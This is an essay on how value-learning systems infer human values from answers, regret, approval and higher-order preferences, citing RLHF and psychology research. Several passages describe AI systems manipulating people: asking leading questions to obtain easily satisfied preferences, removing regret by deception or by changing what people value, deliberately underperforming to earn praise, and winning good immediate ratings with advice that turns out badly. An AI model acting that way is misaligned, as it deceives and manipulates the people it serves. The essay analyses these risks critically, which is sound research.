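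One reply is that we can stop checking without reaching a statement that is beyond doubt. If a normative assumption is part of the definition of a person's reward, as Armstrong holds, we need only a procedure whose results are good enough to serve as that definition. Courts do something similar when they treat the last appeal as final, even though the judges can be wrong.

Armstrong considers a procedure that gathers many statements about values, along with statements about how far to trust them, and fits a model to them all. He asks whether anyone would be comfortable with the result as the definition of human values. He thinks it would be somewhat useful but would probably fail hideously in extreme cases.

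There are at least two reasons to share this worry. People mostly talk about ordinary life, so their statements barely constrain the model's inferences about situations nobody has discussed. Thousands of people may have said that they want less pain and a longer life without mentioning that they would refuse three hundred years under sedation. The statements and the labels can also share the same errors. If nearly everyone in a society flatters themselves about the same thing, the labellers will mark the flattering statements as honest, and collecting more statements and labels will make the system more confident without correcting the error.

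### Wants, reasons and forecasts

There is good evidence that people misreport why they do things. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly, almost everyone denied that it had any effect. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their own judgments much as an onlooker would, by naming whatever cause seems plausible.

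A shopper can be wrong about why she likes a pair of stockings and still be right that she likes them. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accept that people know their own evaluations, emotions and plans better than observers do. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. However, the stockings study is evidence against trusting every sincere answer about which option is better. Position influenced the shopper's answer as well as her explanation, so an observer who believed the answer would credit her with a preference among four identical pairs.

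More recent work has found more accurate self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine features. The participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. When other people saw all of a participant's choices and were paid more for accurate guesses, their guesses had correlations of only about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. The participants therefore seem to have known something about themselves that their choices did not easily reveal to others. They were less accurate about how they had combined the features,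 and between 35 and 47 per cent described their method correctly.

These results support asking people about choices they have not yet made, such as the mother's decision about the new job. They don't show that the weights reflect what people value, because the researchers tested the reports against behaviour. Someone who always picks the home with the best kitchen purely from habit could report this and score a correlation of 1.

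A question about wants is also easy to confuse with a request for a forecast. A smoker might truthfully answer "no" to "Do you want to smoke tomorrow?", "yes" to "Will you smoke tomorrow?" and "for a few minutes" to "Would smoking tomorrow make you happy?" Only the first question is about what the smoker wants. The answer to the second predicts the behaviour that the observer was trying to interpret. A company relies on this second kind of answer when it orders a feed by what users are likely to click on, rather than by what they say they want to see.

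### Defending a choice one did not make

More worryingly, people may not know what they have just said they prefer. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked participants which of two faces was more attractive. In 3 of 15 rounds, they used a card trick to hand the participant the rejected face, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Some people praised features that only the rejected face had. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants failed to notice 87 per cent of the swaps at the time, and 70 per cent remained undetected after the experiment. Psychologists call this failure "choice blindness".

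Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the test with the kind of judgment that companies use to train language models. Fifty people read pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each pair. After four of each person's choices, Wu showed them the response they had rejected, told them they had chosen it and asked why. They did not report 91 per cent of the swaps. One participant had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

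Participants may notice more than they report. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured the pupils of people who were choosing between photographs, since pupils widen with surprise. Their pupils widened after swaps whether or not they mentioned anything, and people failed to report some swaps that they had detected. The pupil evidence on unreported swaps is fairly thin, since only 11 participants contributed to that comparison in the first experiment. A wider pupil also doesn't prove that someone consciously knew what had happened. But if Grassi and colleagues are right, many participants knew which picture they had preferred and invented reasons for the other one. Their explanations would then be insincere, though they would still know their own preferences.

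Weak preferences probably explain part of the effect too. Wu's participants agreed with earlier annotators' labels for the same responses only 56 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. Someone who hardly cares which of two responses is better has little reason to object when their choice is swapped for the other. Choice blindness is therefore poor evidence about strong preferences, such as the smoker's wish to quit, but good evidence about the close calls that make up much of the data on AI responses.

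### What a comparison compares

Developers seldom ask people to describe their values directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two pieces of behaviour, a program fits a reward function to their answers, and a second stage of training optimises the system for that reward function. Even to interpret an answer such as "I prefer this clip", the program has to assume what the person was comparing.

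The usual assumption is that people compare the total reward within each clip:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward in A − reward in B))

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use two clips of a speeding car to show where this goes wrong. The first clip ends just before the car crashes into a brick wall. In the second, a car that was about to crash gets away with only a scrape. Suppose a crash is worth −50, a scrape −1 and everything else 0. The first clip's total reward is 0 and the second's is −1, so the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that a viewer will prefer the first, though most viewers would surely prefer the second.

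Knox and colleagues suggest that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible driving. When actions have predictable results, the lost reward is

best achievable from the start − (reward in the clip + best achievable from the end)

The first car could have avoided any damage at the start but can no longer avoid the crash at the end, so its lost reward is 0 − (0 − 50) = 50. The second car could not avoid a scrape but suffered nothing worse, so its lost reward is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0. In this model, a viewer tends to prefer the clip with less lost reward and would almost certainly choose the second. An observer who wrongly assumes that she compares totals would infer from this choice that she would rather scrape a wall than drive clear of it.

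To see which model fits better, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game with rewards in dollars and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. Because the players had learned the reward function, the researchers could calculate what each model predicted. On a typical comparison, the model based on totals gave the actual answer a probability of about 54 per cent, and the one based on lost reward about 57 per cent. Guessing would give 50, so neither model predicts individual answers well. Even so, the lost-reward model produced nearly optimal driving more often when there were few comparisons to learn from, though both models did well with many.

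Even unlimited answers would not remove the difference. Suppose every step towards a destination has a reward of -1, and we add 2 to make it +1. Two clips of equal length gain the same amount, so someone who compares their totals gives the same answers as before. But the best plan changes from arriving quickly to never arriving. Risk causes a similar problem. A gamble with an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10 is worth taking, but it stops being worth taking if the prize drops to 9. With either prize, someone who compares totals without error ranks winning above staying out and staying out above losing, so her answers don't show whether she should gamble.

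Knox and colleagues prove that answers based on lost reward do not have these gaps. With unlimited comparisons, such answers are enough to identify a reward function that has the same best policies as the true one. However, the proof assumes that the model of how people answer is correct. Without that assumption, the true reward function with its sign flipped predicts the same answers. The model also assumes that people can recognise the best course of action, which is less likely when they know little about the task.

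### Training people to fit the model

If people don't answer as the model assumes, a designer can change the model or try to change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change people's answers without changing what they value. They tested three methods, again using the delivery game. The first showed each clip's total reward or lost reward beside it. The second taught people to calculate one of these quantities and use it to choose. The third changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

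| Method | People per group | Moved answers towards total reward? | Moved answers towards lost reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not clearly |

Training people to calculate lost reward may have failed to carry over to the new game because it tired them, since they reported more trouble concentrating. The training also had less room to change their answers, because untrained people already answered roughly that way. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where each path was likely to lead. The wording significantly shifted answers towards a model other than the one the researchers intended, so a designer can't safely assume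 that a question will have the intended effect.

In most of the tests, answers that fitted the model better also produced better reward functions. The clearest exception was training people to compare totals in the same game. Their answers fitted the model much better, but the reward functions learned from them performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to gaps in what totals can reveal. A designer who checked only how well the model predicted the answers would have missed the poor performance.

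This approach makes a normative assumption true by teaching people to behave in a way that fits it. That can work well in a game, where the researchers supply the reward function and everyone accepts that the aim is to earn dollars. Outside a game, a person asked about "better decision-making" may report what she thinks a sensible person would want. The doughnut lover might choose the café clip for that reason, and nobody could detect the error because nobody would know her true reward function.

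### Whether asking creates the preference

All three versions of the assumption treat an answer as a report of something that existed before the question. Wu argues that people often assemble a preference while answering, from whatever the wording and setting bring to mind. The swaps offer some support for this, because defending a choice can change later ones. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier findings that people liked an option more within seconds of being told they had chosen it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work suggesting that comparisons of AI responses are better understood as survey answers than as observations of stable preferences, partly because people answer differently when they expect their answers to shape a system.

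Wu swapped the responses after people had chosen, which doesn't happen in ordinary data collection, so the 91 per cent figure does not mean that 91 per cent of such comparisons are worthless. But if many answers are unstable for other reasons, developers may not notice. When Wu reversed a random tenth of the labels in a standard set of comparisons, a reward function trained on them lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Wu had to reverse about 16 per cent of the labels for one model, and 33 per cent for another, to halve the average gap between the rewards for preferred and rejected responses.

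Asking people what they want probably creates the preference more on some subjects than on others. In a study by Morris and colleagues, people choosing homes applied much the same weights over 100 choices and could say what those weights were, which suggests that their views were fairly settled, at least for the length of the session. Someone comparing two unfamiliar paragraphs about Lucifer may have no view until she is asked. In that case, being more honest or attentive would not make her answer truer, and whoever writes the question partly decides what she prefers.

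An AI system that writes its own questions could exploit this. If its task is to satisfy whatever preferences people state, it does better when they state ones that are easy to satisfy. An assistant could ask the walker "Shall we avoid the doughnut shop, as you planned?" or "Do you fancy a treat?" and might well get a yes to either. Armstrong contrasts this with a system that assumes the person has a fixed reward function and treats her answers as evidence about it. That system at first has no reason to manipulate her, because changing her answers would not change the reward it is trying to discover. But people may have no fixed reward function, in which case the system's behaviour depends on how it interprets their inconsistencies. Careful questions could reduce the influence on her, but someone would still have to judge which changes in her answers came from reflection and which from the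 wording.

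## Regret, approval and other emotional reactions

People often react to what they have done without being asked. The smoker regrets each cigarette, and the walker may wince at the doughnut in her hand. An observer can infer values from these reactions, as from answers to questions, only by making a further assumption. Armstrong suggests that feelings and expressions of regret carry true information about a person's reward function. He thinks regret is one of the main reasons people see themselves as having particular values.

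### Bad outcomes and bad decisions

*An encompassing account of regret* (Richardson, 2025) defines regret as the discomfort a person feels when things seem worse, given something she values, than they could have been. A person can feel regret without having made a mistake. In a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver who is driving safely hits and injures a child, and he regrets what happened.

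An observer therefore has to separate regret about an outcome from regret about a decision. The driver's regret shows that he values the child's safety, but it isn't evidence that his planner is faulty. Someone who says "I knew it was the wrong decision when I made it" is also reporting a planning error.

Medical researchers make the same distinction. *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making* separates self-reproach for a bad decision from the knowledge that another choice would have turned out better. A common questionnaire asks patients whether they would make the same choice again. This does not fully separate the two, since a patient may answer no just because the treatment failed. Measuring regret before the outcome is known helps to separate them. *Regret on Choice of Colorectal Cancer Screening Modality* describes a study that measured regret before people had their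 screening results, and the researchers concluded that this regret more likely came from how people had decided.

### A sword or a phone

Armstrong gives the example of a person who has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone as a gift. If she gets the sword, she says she is happy with it, and if she gets the phone, she says she is unhappy. Many psychologists would call the second reaction disappointment, because they think regret requires a free choice. Matarazzo, Abbamonte and colleagues (2021) set out to challenge that view in *Regret and Other Emotions Related to Decision-Making*. Richardson's definition covers the second reaction on either view.

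Four numbers, any of which can be negative, describe what she might value:

- **α** is how much more she values the sword than the phone.
- **β** is how much she values saying "happy" rather than "unhappy", whatever she received.
- **γ** is how much more she values saying "happy" if she received the sword.
- **δ** is how much more she values saying "happy" if she received the phone.

At this stage the words are only sounds that she may like or dislike making. After the sword, saying "happy" is worth β + γ more to her than saying "unhappy", and after the phone it is worth β + δ more. A rational planner picks the better option and an anti-rational planner picks the worse one, so her behaviour implies:

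Rational planner: β + γ ≥ 0 and β + δ ≤ 0

Anti-rational planner: β + γ ≤ 0 and β + δ ≥ 0

α appears in neither line because chance decided which gift she received. Her behaviour is therefore compatible with any preference between the gifts. The table gives four accounts that fit her behaviour perfectly, all with β = 0.

| Account of the person | Planner | α | γ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the sword and wants to be truthful | Rational | 3 | 1 | −1 |
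| Prefers the phone and wants to mislead | Rational | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| Prefers the sword and wants to mislead | Anti-rational | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Prefers the phone and wants to be truthful | Anti-rational | −3 | −1 | 1 |

Taking her statements as true adds the condition α ≥ 0, which rules out both accounts on which she prefers the phone. It still allows α = 0, where she values nothing, unless "happy" is read as expressing a definite preference. The condition is also consistent with the anti-rational planner, where she wants the sword and wants to hide that fact, but blurts it out every time.

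Given our assumption that she prefers the sword, observing more of her behaviour helps us infer how her planner works. Suppose she can choose between two boxes and picks the one that usually contains the sword. Her planner must then be rational about boxes. It could still be anti-rational about speech, but that would make it more complicated than a planner that is rational about both. If she also queues for swords and bids for them at auctions, the exception for speech looks increasingly arbitrary.

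Simplicity alone cannot distinguish the sensible pair from its sign-flipped version. It helps here because the assumption about her statements has already ruled out the flipped version, which reverses her preference for the sword along with all the others.

The argument is weaker when what she says depends on context. If her grandmother gave her the phone and is watching her unwrap it, she will probably say she is happy even if she isn't. The rule for when to believe her then needs exceptions for politeness, jokes, and remarks that are really about the wrapping paper. With enough exceptions, a sensible planner and a complicated rule may be no simpler than an odd planner and a simple rule. Armstrong concludes that the assumption is still somewhat useful, but that getting the most from it would take a much better understanding of regret. The assumption relies on both her own later judgment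 and the judgment of whoever decides which of her reactions are sincere.

### How far to trust regret

Richardson gives the example of a personnel officer who tells a rejected applicant that the employer regrets the decision, though she herself feels no regret and doesn't think the rejection regrettable. Her feelings may be better evidence than her words, and an observer might look for signs of them in the brain. Regret can also reveal a value that a person's statements leave out. A man who has always said he doesn't care about his parents' house may be surprised by how much he minds when they sell it. I don't think we should dismiss his reaction as confusion, since nothing in his earlier statements would have revealed the attachment.

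Some people regret nearly everything, and if someone would have regretted either choice, their regret is no evidence that they made the wrong one. *Regret and Therapeutic Decisions in Multiple Sclerosis Care* summarises a study of 221 physicians in which those who tended to search for the best possible option reported more regret than those who settled for a good enough one. An observer should therefore compare a person's regrets with one another, not with other people's.

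The strength of regret is also a poor measure of how much someone has lost. In *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined* (Fernandez-Duque and Landers, 2008), students arranged household products by price in two different ways and bet on one arrangement for a chance to win $10. Some then learned that the arrangement they had rejected was correct, and others that both were wrong. When they marked their regret on a 225-millimetre line, the average was 146 millimetres for those who had rejected the correct arrangement and 66 for the others, although everyone had missed the same $10.

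People are not very good at predicting regret either. Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues (2004), in *Looking forward to looking backward*, found that students overestimated how much more they would regret nearly winning a contest than clearly losing it. Subway riders made the same error about nearly catching a train. But the contest offered losers a consolation prize, which may have reduced their regret. Fernandez-Duque and Landers found the opposite when there was no such prize: students who imagined the near miss predicted an average regret rating of 104 millimetres, while those who experienced it gave an average of 146. The second average excluded 12 of the 30 students who experienced the near miss, because they doubted what they had been told about the games. Including them would lower it to about 125, so the true gap may be smaller. *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* also reports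 errors in both directions, so an observer can't correct predictions by always scaling them up or always scaling them down.

The regret people report also depends on when they are asked. The psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec argued that people regret their actions more in the short term and their failures to act more in the long term. The nurse who retrains as a carpenter might regret it in her first month, but if she had stayed in nursing, she might have regretted that at seventy. Psychologists also disagree about which regrets last. *Past and future regret and missed opportunities* describes one theory on which regret persists while a person can still change things, because it prompts her to act, and another on which it is strongest once the opportunity has gone. An assistant that prioritised the strongest regrets would be helping with problems a person can still fix if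 the first theory is right, but often with problems she can no longer fix if the second is.

### Regret as something to avoid

Regret can be evidence about other things a person values, but she may also value avoiding regret itself. Regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, includes avoiding regret among people's aims. It can explain the choices in Allais's problem, since only the first gamble carries a risk of regretting a lost certainty. A man who has played the same lottery numbers for years may keep buying tickets because he would hate to see those numbers win in a week he skipped. If avoiding that feeling is one of his aims, buying the ticket may not be a mistake.

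The desire to avoid regret can also lead to worse decisions. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes physicians who had a patient die while they were monitoring a small aneurysm instead of operating. They tended to operate sooner on later patients, even against guidelines, apparently to avoid further regret. An observer who took these later choices as evidence of what is best for patients would be learning from the bad outcome, even though the decision to monitor may have been sound.

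### Being glad either way

People also decide what they should do by considering what they expect to be glad they did. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) describes concluding that she should work on her paper instead of going to a film, because she knew she would be glad of it the next day. This reasoning seems sensible here, but it goes wrong when the choice itself shapes what a person will later care about.

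Harman considers a fourteen-year-old deciding whether to have a child now. Waiting would mean having a different child later, but either way she will love the child she has and be glad of her choice. Her gladness would be reasonable and well informed in both cases, so it cannot show which choice is better.

Harman argues that the girl can go wrong even though she will be glad either way, because her life will go much better if she waits. Her later gladness would come from love for a particular child, whom she does not yet love when she has to decide. Harman therefore denies that people should always prefer now what they can expect to reasonably prefer later with information at least as good.

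Later feelings are more informative if a person would be glad after one choice and sorry after the other, although Harman has some doubts about that case too. An observer can see only how she feels after the choice she made. To find out how she would have felt after the other, the observer has to rely on people who chose differently or on a simulation.

### Approval as a training signal

Approval is a reaction to what somebody else does. In 2009 Knox and Stone introduced TAMER, a method in which a person praises or scolds a program as it acts. The program learns to predict this feedback for each action in each situation, then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. The method assumes that feedback depends on the action and not on how the learner usually behaves.

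In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption by asking people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told participants that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same detour around the green squares. Participants rated each step from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (high praise).

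People gave the first step of the detour an average of 9.8 if their dog had previously been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. Approval of the same step therefore depended on how the dog had behaved before.

The researchers' alternative method, COACH, assumes that feedback measures improvement:

feedback = value of the action − average value of what the learner does now

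Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 0, the detour 5 and the shortest safe route 10. A dog that usually crosses the green squares gets 5 for taking the detour, while one that usually takes the shortest safe route gets −5. The formula also explains why trainers stop praising good behaviour once it becomes routine. However, it does not fit the experiment perfectly. It predicts 0 for a dog that repeats its usual detour, but participants gave that dog the lowest average rating.

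A robot that misreads approval can stop doing what it was rewarded for. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rewards in quick succession, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still. They gave it one reward for this, and it drove off. A single reward was much less than the program had learned to predict for staying, so it lowered its estimate for staying below its estimate for moving forward. With COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely. One of the researchers used COACH to teach the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each, but ordinary users might not have given feedback so skilfully.

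Both methods are now mainly of historical interest, but the problem they address remains. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main lesson of this work is that human feedback is not itself a reward. To infer what a person values from her approval, an observer also has to know what she was expecting. For example, parents who applaud a toddler's drawing are judging it by what they expect of a toddler, and do not prefer it to a professional's.

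### Ratings after the outcome

People who rate an AI assistant at the end of a conversation have to guess how its advice will turn out, and the assistant can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this influence by delaying the rating. After a shopper decides what to buy, a language model simulates the result, and the evaluator sees it before giving feedback. The simulation does not depend on what the assistant said about the product, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes.

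Liang and colleagues trained one shopping assistant on immediate ratings and another on hindsight ratings. A language model playing the shopper supplied both kinds of rating. They then tested the assistants with 200 people in ten scenarios. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant about the products. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

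| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value to the shopper is −1 for a product that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price. On average, people who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings would have done better to buy nothing, yet they were just as satisfied at first. This is good evidence that immediate approval does not always reflect serious failures.

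The test suited hindsight unusually well, because the researchers had told people what to want and whether a television has 8K resolution is a matter of fact. People who bought nothing received no further information, so their second ratings could not reflect a good product they had missed. Simulating the outcome would also not settle the fourteen-year-old's decision, since an accurate simulation would show her glad whichever option she chose.

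### Getting rid of the feeling

A system that aims to minimise regret may do so without helping anyone. Richardson points out that a person can stop regretting something only by changing what she values, or her view of how things are or could have been. An assistant could replace the phone the woman received with a sword, convince her that no sword was ever available, or persuade her to stop caring about swords. All three would end her regret, but only the replacement clearly gives her what she valued. An assistant could also spare the lottery player his regret by hiding the winning numbers from him. Armstrong therefore warns that we need to balance this assumption with others to avoid building a mere regret-minimiser.

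Seeking approval has similar dangers. Because people praise improvement, a program could earn more praise by performing badly until its trainer expected little of it and then improving. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier research in which programs that treated praise as a reward fell into unintended loops of behaviour that kept earning praise.

There is some evidence that approval can conflict with people's interests in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude, looking for cases where it might distort users' beliefs or take over their value judgments and personal decisions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a higher than usual share of positive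 ratings. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Their regret seems better evidence of what they valued than a thumbs-up would have been, because by then they had seen what they sent. But Sharma and colleagues note that the high ratings could also reflect a lasting wish to defer to the assistant.

Changing what someone regrets is not always manipulation. A man who regrets never becoming a doctor may be grateful to a friend who talks him out of the regret. Whether the friend has helped him seems to depend on whether he wanted to stop regretting it, which we can't infer from his regret alone.

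## Preferences about one's own preferences

Meta-preferences are preferences about which preferences to have or act on. The man would have one if he wanted to stop regretting his career, and the smoker's wish to be rid of the craving is another. Most people would take that wish as a sign that the craving is the smoker's problem rather than one of the smoker's values. A system could apply the same reasoning to everyone and let each person decide which of their impulses are mistakes.

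### Willing and unwilling addicts

Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, argued that people seem to be the only animals that can want to have, or not to have, certain desires. He illustrated this with two drug addicts who both crave the drug and take it. The unwilling addict wants a different desire to win, while the willing addict is content with the craving and would not give it up. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, points out that neither man controls what he does, but that they differ in whether taking the drug expresses who he is. Frankfurt also describes a "wanton", who acts on his desires and does not care which of them moves him. All three could have the same record of drug purchases.

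A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, which makes it different from a moral belief, a resolution or a prediction. The unwilling addict might think drugs are morally harmless and want to lose his craving because it bores him, while someone else might think drugs are wicked and have no wish to change. The addict could also resolve to stay clean tonight just to win a bet, and he could feel either relief or dread when he predicts that he will have quit by spring.

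In practice, the evidence for a meta-preference is mixed. Steiner, in *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, lists three things we might mean by saying that a smoker wants to quit. The smoker might take a pill that ended the habit, might talk and feel in certain ways about smoking, or might edit the code of a powerful AI so that it didn't count smoking as a real preference. Steiner thinks these share a pattern but not an essence. A person can also show one without another, for example by complaining about smoking for years but refusing the pill.

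### Letting the person decide what is an error

The proposed normative assumption is that a person's impulses are values if she endorses them and errors if she disowns them. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, an online essay, proposes a version in which something counts as a bias only if the person regards it as one at some level. This includes influences she would rather not have, such as prejudice or worry, and the lack of qualities she wants her decisions to have, such as day-to-day consistency.

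Three women might take the walker's route and all end up with a doughnut. The first wishes the smell of frying didn't tempt her, so under the assumption her lapse is a flaw in her planner and she values the café. The second likes being the sort of person who abandons a plan for a doughnut, so she made no mistake. The third has never thought about it, so the assumption can't be used to decide whether she made one.

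A person can disown an impulse without wanting its opposite. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* gives the example of someone who isn't worried about her weight and rejects the aim of being slim without aiming to be fat. Similarly, the walker may disown the pull of the smell and still enjoy doughnuts, because she only objects to the smell determining when she has one.

With a list of biases, the modeller had to decide whether the walker's steep discount on the future was a defect in her planning or part of what she valued. Using her preferences about her own preferences lets the walker decide instead, and her answer can cover biases that no psychologist has named.

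### The same problem one level up

However, disowning an impulse is also behaviour, just as answering a question is. Adding what the walker says and does about her temptations to the record of her walks gives us a larger policy. Armstrong and Mindermann proved their result for any policy, so it holds for this one too.

The sign-flipped twin also still fits her behaviour when her reward function includes how much she values being free of temptation, because its two minus signs still cancel. On the flipped account, she enjoys being tempted by the smell and says the opposite. If she adds that she is glad to have such high standards, the minus sign reverses that as well. Adding more levels of preference doesn't rule out the twin, because each level can be reversed in the same way.

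To resolve the ambiguity, an observer has to assume that what people report about their meta-preferences is true. Suppose the walker says she wishes the smell didn't tempt her. All the accounts below fit what she does and says, and assuming that her statement is true rules out only half of them.

| Account of the walker | Possible if her report is true? |
|---|---|
| She values nothing | No |
| Her planner works against her, and all her values are reversed, including the wish | No |
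| She likes being tempted and is lying about it | No |
| Her planner works against her except when she talks about temptation | Yes |
| She values everything she did apart from giving in to the smell | Yes |
| She wants to be free of all cravings, not just this one | Yes |

A planner that works against her except on one topic is more complicated than an ordinary one, so simplicity can now count against it, as it did for the woman who said she was happy with the sword. Simplicity helps less with the last two rows. People have disowned only a few of their habits, and an observer who treats all the others as values will conclude that the walker values turning left at a corner where she does so without thinking. It is also unclear how much she meant to disown. "I wish the smell didn't tempt me" is true whether she minds only the temptation from this shop or every craving she has ever had.

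What people report about these preferences may also be false. Frankfurt accepts that a person can want something without knowing it, or while wrongly believing that he doesn't want it. The same is presumably true of wants about wants, and people are also tempted to claim the ones that sound admirable. The wording of a question can also change the answer, so *Learning (meta-)preferences* suggests using only evidence that the system cannot influence, such as what the person did over the past year. That would prevent leading questions, but it would leave little evidence, because most people say very little in a typical year about which of their desires they would like to lose.

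### Why a higher wish should count for more

Suppose a smoker truthfully reports wanting a cigarette and also wanting to stop wanting cigarettes. The second desire is about the first, but that does not obviously make it the smoker's real view. The smoker may have picked it up from friends and given it no more thought than the craving.

The philosopher Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt's account of higher-order volitions in 1975, asking, "What gives these volitions any special relation to 'oneself'?" (quoted in Peeters, *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*). Appealing to a still higher wish only raises the same question about that wish. Watson also thought it arbitrary to stop this regress by saying that the person has made a decisive commitment.

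Frankfurt replied that a commitment can end the regress to ever higher-order desires without being arbitrary, and compared it to checking a sum. Someone adds up a column of figures and checks the total. He could go on checking for ever, but at some point he decides that no further checking is warranted. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, this is a decision, and not necessarily a judgment that he would never find a conflict. A person identifies with a desire in a similar way. If she does so wholeheartedly, she is fully resolved, and asking whether she also endorses her endorsement adds nothing.

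The comparison explains how someone can reasonably stop checking, but not why she would be right. A man who always forgets to carry the same digit will get the same wrong total every time, and will stop checking with complete confidence. Similarly, a person can be wholeheartedly wrong about what is good for her if there is a fact about it. If there is no such fact, her commitment may settle the matter, but an observer still has to tell from her behaviour that she has made that commitment.

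### Huckleberry Finn's sympathy

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is a boy from a slaveholding town who travels down the Mississippi with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Huck believes what the town taught him, that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, so he sets out to report Jim. But when two armed men looking for runaways ask who is on the raft, he can't bring himself to do it. He lies to protect Jim and afterwards blames himself for being weak.

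The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck acts well and for good reasons, although he doesn't recognise them as good. He has come to see Jim as a person like himself, and his sympathy is better than the principle he endorses. An assistant that treated disowned impulses as errors would follow the principle and help Huck hand Jim over.

Huck's case supports Watson's objection. Huck's wish to obey his conscience is one more attitude, and he absorbed it from people who kept slaves. Relying on his moral beliefs instead of his higher-order wishes wouldn't help, because he also believes he is doing wrong.

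Frankfurt's reply does better, up to a point. At the river Huck is torn and has not wholeheartedly committed himself to anything, so the assistant would have no verdict to act on. Later in the novel he decides to help Jim, and expects to go to hell for it. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, Frankfurt's later work allows a person to identify with a desire without approving of it. Huck's decision could therefore make the sympathy his own even while he thinks it wicked. But a Huck who had no doubts about slavery, and whose voice merely failed him when the men asked, would be wholehearted about turning Jim in. His sympathy would then count only as an error.

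A defender of the assumption could answer that it is meant to find Huck's values, whether or not they are good, and that the doubt-free Huck simply has bad values. This is consistent, but it means somebody else has to protect Jim. Anyone who insists that Huck's sympathy shows his real values is probably relying on their own moral views, since most of us would deny that a man who flinches at foreigners and hates himself for it shows his real values when he flinches. So we can't fix the assumption by always trusting the impulse over the principle.

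### Where to stop

One way to settle conflicts between levels is to rank them and let the higher level override the lower. *Learning (meta-)preferences* does this, and allows three levels above ordinary preferences. The essay shows why more than one might be useful. The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, offered apple or blueberry pie, chose apple. When the waitress returned and said there was also cherry, he supposedly replied that in that case he would have the blueberry. Many people would want to avoid choosing like this, and so have a meta-preference that options they don't take should not affect their choice.

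Suppose a guest takes the second-largest slice of cake so as not to seem greedy. If someone had already removed the largest slice, she would have taken a smaller one, so an option she doesn't take affects her choice. This conflicts with the meta-preference that such options shouldn't matter, but hardly anyone would call her behaviour a mistake. A preference one level higher, to make an exception for good manners, resolves the conflict in favour of her choice.

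If higher-order preferences always override lower ones, the preferences with the least evidence behind them get the most weight. Few people have views three levels up, and those they express are often sweeping. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* warns that people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a system carried them out. Someone might sincerely say that all her values should be consistent, without meaning that she would give up loving her children if that love conflicted with her other values. A system can avoid this by letting a strong ordinary preference outweigh a vague higher-order one, but then a preference's level no longer determines whether it prevails.

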